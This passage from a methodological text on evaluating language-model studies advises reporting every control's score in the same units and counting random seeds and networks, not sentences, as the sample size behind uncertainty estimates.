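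Every control needs its own score in the same units, including controls whose results weaken the claim. If a paper says only that the model "beat the control", readers can't tell whether the lead was 0.01 or 0.20. Where the choice of baseline is debatable, a series of baselines, like the nested floors Garg used for Othello, is more informative than a single one. The checklists that Bots and colleagues provide for epidemiologists also cover the reason for each control, its assumptions and its limitations. Most of those items would apply to language models unchanged.

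An uncertainty estimate has to reflect variation in whatever the claim generalises over. An interval computed by resampling sentences shows how the score might change with other sentences, but not with other people or other training runs. If a study tests three random-weight networks on 10,000 sentences, its sample size for a claim about random-weight networks in general is three.

For the same reason, a paper should state the number of random seeds separately for the shuffles, the train–test splits, the random-weight networks and any models it trained. Ben-Ami and colleagues report using a single seed throughout and computing their intervals by resampling videos with the fitted splits held fixed. When they repeated one analysis with the same seed, the AUC was 0.8055 instead of 0.8056. This is evidence that the code gives stable results, but measuring how much the score depends on the random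 choices would require runs with different seeds.
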